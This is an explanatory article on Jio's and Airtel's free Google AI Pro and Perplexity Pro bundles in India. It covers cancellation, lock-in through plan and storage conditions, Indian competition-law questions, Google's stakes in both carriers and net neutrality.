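The monthly price of Google AI Pro, ₹1,950, is also below the limit. Jio's instructions for claiming the subscription do not include adding a card, but Croma's *How to claim free Google AI Pro subscription as a Jio user* warns that customers may have to pay after 18 months and suggests setting a reminder to cancel. The risk of being charged is probably greatest for people who already have a payment method in their Google account.

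To cancel, a user opens "Manage subscription" in Gemini's settings and selects "Cancel membership". Under Google's terms for a separate student offer, people who cancel early may keep their benefits until the free period ends. If Jio's offer works the same way, customers do not need to wait until the last week to cancel.

### Staying on a Jio plan

Airtel customers could change carriers without losing Perplexity Pro. The subscription stayed active even if their Airtel plan ran out, according to Gadgets To Use's *Airtel’s One-Year Free Perplexity Pro Subscription* (2025). Jio customers have to keep an eligible plan for the full 18 months.

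The minimum plan price was ₹349 at first. On 11 February 2026, Jio's terms extended the offer to customers on plans from ₹299 with 1.5 gigabytes of data a day, according to Vrushali.S in *Jio Gemini Pro Offer Last Date*. These customers also had to keep such a plan throughout. The same terms had already set 29 October 2026 as the offer's closing date, so Jio had decided well before its stock market listing to end the offer around then.

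TelecomTalk asked in *Jio Is Bundling More With Rs 349* whether Jio was creating a system in which customers must keep spending to retain their benefits. Such a requirement could make customers less likely to leave after a price rise. In May 2026, Vrushali.S relayed speculation that Jio might raise prices by 10% to 15%. A 15% increase would add about ₹52 to a ₹349 recharge. A customer who valued Google AI Pro at only ₹100 a month would have reason to accept the increase, even if a rival's phone service had become slightly cheaper. The switching cost depends on what the customer thinks the subscription is worth, which may be far below its list value.

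### Files in Google storage

Customers may find the storage harder to give up than Gemini. Jio's offer included 2 terabytes at first and 5 terabytes later, shared between Google Drive, Gmail and Google Photos. A free Google account has 15 gigabytes, so a customer could store more than 300 times that much without paying.

When Google AI Pro ends, the extra storage ends too. Under the student offer's terms, people over the limit must delete files or buy a Google One membership before they can store anything new. TelecomTalk's *Jio AI Offer with Google Now Live for Everyone* similarly warned Jio customers to remember the end date when filling their storage. Gmail shares the limit, so an overfull account can also stop receiving email.

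A customer who has uploaded 500 gigabytes of photos and videos would need time and storage space to move them elsewhere, and many phones hold only 128 or 256 gigabytes. The customer could buy a hard drive, delete most of the files or pay Google to keep storing them. Google sells smaller, cheaper plans than the one at ₹1,950 a month, but the customer would still need one large enough for the files.

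The plan condition makes this problem worse, because a Jio customer who switches carriers halfway through the free subscription could lose it and the storage at the same time, months before they expected to have to sort through their files.

### How strong is the lock-in?

Customers can avoid much of this lock-in by cancelling before the first charge, returning to a free tier or using another assistant. Someone who asks a few questions a week and stores little data would not lose much. People who rely on Google AI Pro's higher limits would lose more, and Google also stops them from continuing chats they created with Pro once the subscription ends.

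Many Indian phones hold two SIMs, so a customer could also use Airtel for calls and data while keeping a Jio number for Google AI Pro. The Jio plan would cost ₹349 every 28 days, or about ₹4,550 a year, compared with ₹23,400 for Google AI Pro at its monthly price. This makes sense for a heavy user who would otherwise pay Google, but they would still be paying Jio for a full plan while using Airtel for most of their calls and data.

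## Do the bundles harm competition?

The bundles probably made it harder for Indian companies to sell their own AI assistants, but there is little evidence that the bundles broke India's competition law. By Airtel's account, its exclusive deal barred other carriers from offering Perplexity but left Airtel free to offer other AI services. ChatGPT stayed well ahead of both bundled products without a carrier's backing. Nobody appears to have made a public complaint about the AI bundles to the Competition Commission of India, which enforces the law.

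### The complaint

Vivek Raghavan is a founder of Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds its own AI models. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said that giving away the most advanced models would "probably be called dumping" in any other industry, according to PTI's *Sarvam AI*. He added that Indian models could advance further only if people used them widely.

His argument is strongest when combined with the carriers' role. An Indian company has to recover the cost of training a model, but few people will pay for its assistant if a leading foreign one comes free with their phone plan. The Indian company also can't reach those people as cheaply as its American competitors can, because most Indians use Airtel or Jio and both have promoted an American product. With fewer users, it earns less and has fewer conversations to learn from, so its model falls further behind. By the time the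 American companies start charging, there may be no Indian rival to keep their prices down.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, described the carriers' role as "quiet, commercial gatekeeping" in Analytics India Magazine's *The Heavy Price of Free AI in India*. The lawyer Isha Suri and the economist Rajat Kathuria similarly argue in *How exclusive partnerships shape the AI landscape and competition* that carriers could influence which AI companies win, partly because people tend to stick with the service already on their phone.

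In trade law, dumping usually means selling goods abroad for less than their price at home. India's anti-dumping duties apply to imported goods, not online services, so Sarvam would have to rely on competition law.

### The case for the bundles

Airtel's deal also helped Perplexity, a small company, challenge Google. Storyboard18 described the deal as an attempt to bypass Google, which owns Android, Chrome, YouTube and Maps and can promote its own AI through all of them. Perplexity has a web browser, Comet, but no product with comparable reach. Without the deal, many of the people who tried Perplexity would probably have kept searching with Google.

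Suri and Kathuria reply that Perplexity is "hardly an 'underdog'", because its investors include Jeff Bezos and Nvidia and it depends on other companies' models. But a company can use OpenAI's models and still take search users from Google. The stronger objection is that Google soon offered a longer free period through a larger carrier, which reduced whatever advantage Perplexity had gained.

Supporters also argue that the offers widened access to AI. Inc42 expected deals like Airtel's to help first-time users in smaller cities. That benefit is easy to overstate, because Perplexity, Google and OpenAI already had free tiers and Jio's offer required a 5G plan.

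### Exclusive deals

Under Section 3 of the Competition Act 2002, an exclusive agreement between a supplier and a distributor is illegal only if it significantly harms competition or is likely to. The Commission weighs how much the agreement shuts out rivals against benefits such as better products for consumers.

Airtel told TechCrunch that no other Indian carrier could offer Perplexity's services to its subscribers. This exclusivity restricted Jio and the smaller carriers, but Jio found a substitute in Google within four months. People could still get Perplexity without Airtel, and Perplexity already had a partnership with Paytm, a large Indian payments app. Airtel's statement did not mention any limit on Airtel promoting ChatGPT or an Indian assistant. Such a limit would be more worrying, because it would close one of the two main carriers to Perplexity's rivals.

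*Material Influence in the Age of AI*, a paper by two law students (Singh and Singh, 2026), compares the deal with a case that the taxi company Meru Cabs brought against Ola and Uber. The Commission declined to intervene in that case because drivers and passengers could use several apps. AI users can also use several assistants, and installing a second one is free.

### Tying

A company ties two products when it makes customers who want one take the other as well. Singh and Singh consider Airtel's bundle non-coercive because customers did not have to sign up for Perplexity. Jio's customers did not have to sign up for Google AI Pro either, although those who ignored it got no discount on their phone plan. Google also sold the subscription separately, so nobody had to join Jio to buy it.

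A free product can still harm competition. In 2004 the European Commission ruled against Microsoft for including Windows Media Player with Windows, a case that Suri and Kathuria cite as a precedent. Users paid nothing extra for the player, but it was already on their computers, which made it harder for other media players to compete. Airtel and Jio customers had to find the offer, claim it and sign in to an account, so the bundles are less likely to win users by default. A carrier that preinstalled an assistant on its phones would be closer to the Microsoft case.

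### Pricing below cost

Section 4 of the Act forbids a dominant company from selling below cost to reduce competition or eliminate competitors. The Commission applied this rule to Jio in 2017, after Airtel complained about the free calls and data Jio had offered when it entered the market in September 2016. Airtel alleged that Jio was pricing below its average variable cost, which is the cost per customer excluding fixed expenses such as building a network. It also accused Reliance of funding the free service with money from its other businesses.

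The Commission dismissed Airtel's complaint against Jio on 9 June 2017, in *Bharti Airtel Limited Vs. Reliance Industries Limited & Other* (2017). Jio had 6.4% of mobile customers, while Airtel led with 23.5%, according to MediaNama's *Here's why CCI dismissed Airtel's complaint against Jio* (2017). The Commission found that Jio was not dominant and that a newcomer could use short-term offers to attract customers from established companies. Phartiyal (2017) reported in *Indian regulator says Reliance Jio telecom offers not anti-competitive* that free services raise concerns only when a dominant company offers them to exclude competitors.

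Like Jio in 2016, Perplexity in 2025 was a newcomer with a temporary free offer. ChatGPT had more than five times as many monthly users in India as Perplexity, according to TechCrunch. Google is much richer than Perplexity, but it also trailed ChatGPT in India. A complainant would therefore have trouble showing that either company was dominant in AI assistants.

The carriers' position has changed more since 2017. Suri and Kathuria give Airtel 390 million users and nearly 34% of the market, which implies a market of about 1.15 billion users. Jio's 506 million customers would be about 44% of that, or slightly less without its home broadband customers. The Act sets no market share at which a company becomes dominant, and a complainant can't add the two carriers' shares together. Jio could no longer defend itself as a newcomer, but it could argue that customers can still keep their numbers when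 they switch carriers, a point the Commission counted against dominance in 2017.

Section 4 also forbids a company from using dominance in one market to enter or protect its position in another. A complainant could instead argue that Jio used its strength in mobile service, or Google its strength in search, to win the market for AI assistants. This is probably the best legal argument against Jio's bundle, but the complainant would have to prove both dominance and its misuse.

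The cost test is also difficult to apply. Training a model is mostly a fixed cost, so average variable cost covers little more than the computing needed to answer users' questions. Customers paid nothing, which is still less than the industry estimate of $2 per Perplexity subscription. But Inc42 suggests that Airtel could absorb this cost in its budget for attracting and keeping customers. If Airtel paid Perplexity at least $2 per subscription, Perplexity was not selling below cost. The Commission might then ask whether Airtel's phone plans covered their costs with Perplexity included, and they probably did.

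Anyone can take a case to the Commission, which can also open one itself. By early December 2026 there was no sign of an investigation or a ruling on the bundles, though the Commission may have received a complaint that it has not made public.

### Did the bundles shut out rivals?

The bundles did not close the Indian market to well-known American products. ChatGPT led the market before the bundles and had no exclusive carrier deal, yet in December 2025 it still had more than four times as many daily users as Gemini. Claude also gained paying customers without a carrier deal.

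This is much weaker evidence about Indian companies. OpenAI had a famous product and enough money to give away a year of ChatGPT Go itself, which Sarvam could not easily do. The bundles may have barely affected ChatGPT while taking users that a smaller company needed.

But the carriers were only part of Sarvam's problem. If the Commission had banned both bundles in November 2025, Sarvam would still have had to compete with a free year of ChatGPT Go and the free tiers of every major assistant. A ban on exclusive carrier deals could help an Indian company reach users, but it would not make them more willing to pay.

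### Which Indian companies are exposed?

Few Indian AI companies compete directly with Gemini or ChatGPT. According to Nayyar (2026), about two-thirds of the startups surveyed for the Competition Commission of India's *Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* build applications, and only 3% develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that assistants run on. Free subscriptions do little harm to a startup that sells customer service software to banks, but they could do more harm to one that sells study help or image editing to consumers, because the bundles include similar tools.

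Ankush Sabharwal, founder of the conversational AI company CoRover, expected some short-term effects on startups and told Analytics India Magazine that things were "still taking shape". Ashutosh Singh, who runs the startup RevRag.AI, worried more about the country's dependence on Western companies and contrasted India with China, which has developed and adopted its own models.

The startups in the Commission's survey were more concerned about resources than about free competitors. Asked about barriers to entry, 68% named the availability of data, 61% the cost of cloud services and 56% access to funding. In a separate question about competition problems, 22% named predatory pricing and 5% exclusionary practices. The Commission published the study on 6 October 2025, more than three weeks before Jio's offer, so these answers can't measure the effect of both bundles. But they suggest that Indian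 companies would have struggled to build a rival to Gemini even without the bundles.

According to the study, large technology companies could make it harder for smaller ones to enter the market by building AI into search engines, browsers and operating systems. In response, the Competition Commission of India (2025) planned workshops and a think tank, and urged companies to audit their own AI systems. Nayyar, of the research and advocacy group IT for Change, argues that with this approach the Commission will act only after harm has occurred, when a leading company may already have locked in its users.

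Nayyar wants India to revive the draft Digital Competition Bill of 2024, which would set rules in advance for large digital companies. The government had not introduced it in Parliament when he wrote. The services he lists include search engines and cloud computing, so the bill could cover Google, but he does not mention phone carriers. Even with such a law, Sarvam would need another way, such as government contracts, to get the large-scale use that Raghavan wants.

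### Google's shares in both carriers

Google is a shareholder in both Jio Platforms and Bharti Airtel. It owned 7.73% of Jio Platforms before the company's shares began trading on 28 October 2026, a debut reported in IANS's *Jio Platforms shares trade nearly flat after strong listing* (2026). In its draft prospectus, Jio Platforms proposed to add up to 270 million new shares to the existing 8.94 billion. If it issued all of them and Google bought none, Google's stake would have fallen to about 7.5%:

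691 million ÷ (8,939 million + 270 million) ≈ 7.5%.

Google's stake in Airtel was much smaller, at 1.17% in March 2026, according to Motilal Oswal's *Bharti Airtel*. When Google invested in 2022, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the deal in Airtel's announcement as both a commercial and an equity investment.

These holdings give Google a small financial reason to want both carriers to do well. If the AI offer raised the value of Jio Platforms by ₹100, Google's stake would gain about ₹7.50. The holdings don't give Google control, since Reliance owned 66.43% of Jio Platforms before the share sale.

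The holdings also don't explain well which AI company each carrier chose. Meta owned 9.98% of Jio Platforms, more than Google did, and has its own AI assistant, but Jio gave its customers Google's. Google was a shareholder in Airtel too, but Airtel promoted Perplexity, which competes with Google in search.

A small shareholder can sometimes have more influence than its stake suggests. Singh and Singh describe how the Commission fined Goldman Sachs over a 3.81% investment in Biocon Biologics that came with veto rights and access to board information. Whether Google has influence over Jio therefore depends on its rights as well as the size of its stake. But the fine was for failing to get approval for the investment. Even if Google has such influence, that would not make the free subscription illegal.

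### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that carriers should treat all internet traffic equally. In 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) banned carriers from charging different prices for data depending on the website or app. The ban ended Free Basics, a scheme in which Facebook and the carrier Reliance Communications gave people free access to a limited set of websites. Airtel Zero, which let customers use certain apps without paying for data, also ended.

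Both schemes were forms of zero-rating, which lets customers use a particular app or site without it counting against their data allowance. TRAI considered judging such offers case by case but decided this would leave companies unsure what they could do, according to the ruling quoted in Stanford CIS's *Jio wants Net Neutrality exceptions for Specialised and Managed services, Payments*.

A free AI subscription changes the price of the app but not the price of data. Airtel customers paid the same rate for data whether they used Perplexity or ChatGPT. Jio's main plans for the Google offer included unlimited 5G data, so zero-rating Gemini would have made little difference to customers on 5G. The subscriptions therefore seem to comply with the 2016 rule, although, as with Free Basics, a carrier chooses which company's service its customers get for free.

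Jio did list net neutrality as a risk in its 2026 draft prospectus, but for a different reason. It warned that the rules could limit its ability to offer "differentiated or premium services for enterprise applications", as quoted in Outlook Money's *Straight Out Of Science Fiction* (2026). The concern is network slicing, a 5G technique that divides one physical network into several virtual ones with different speeds or delays. For example, a carrier could sell a gamer a connection with less delay.

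Jio has asked TRAI to review the net neutrality rules so that it can sell such services, according to *Jio requests TRAI to revisit net neutrality framework for 5G SA era*. It also told the telecommunications department on 25 May 2026 that the existing rules permit network slicing. *Reliance Jio defends 5G network slicing as Airtel faces net neutrality scrutiny* (2026) reports that Airtel had just defended its own priority plan against claims that it violated net neutrality.

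If a carrier reserved a faster slice of its network for its partner's assistant, rival assistants would respond more slowly than the partner's on the same phone, and their makers could not fix this by improving their products or cutting prices. Selling a faster connection for every app would not favour one AI company over another.
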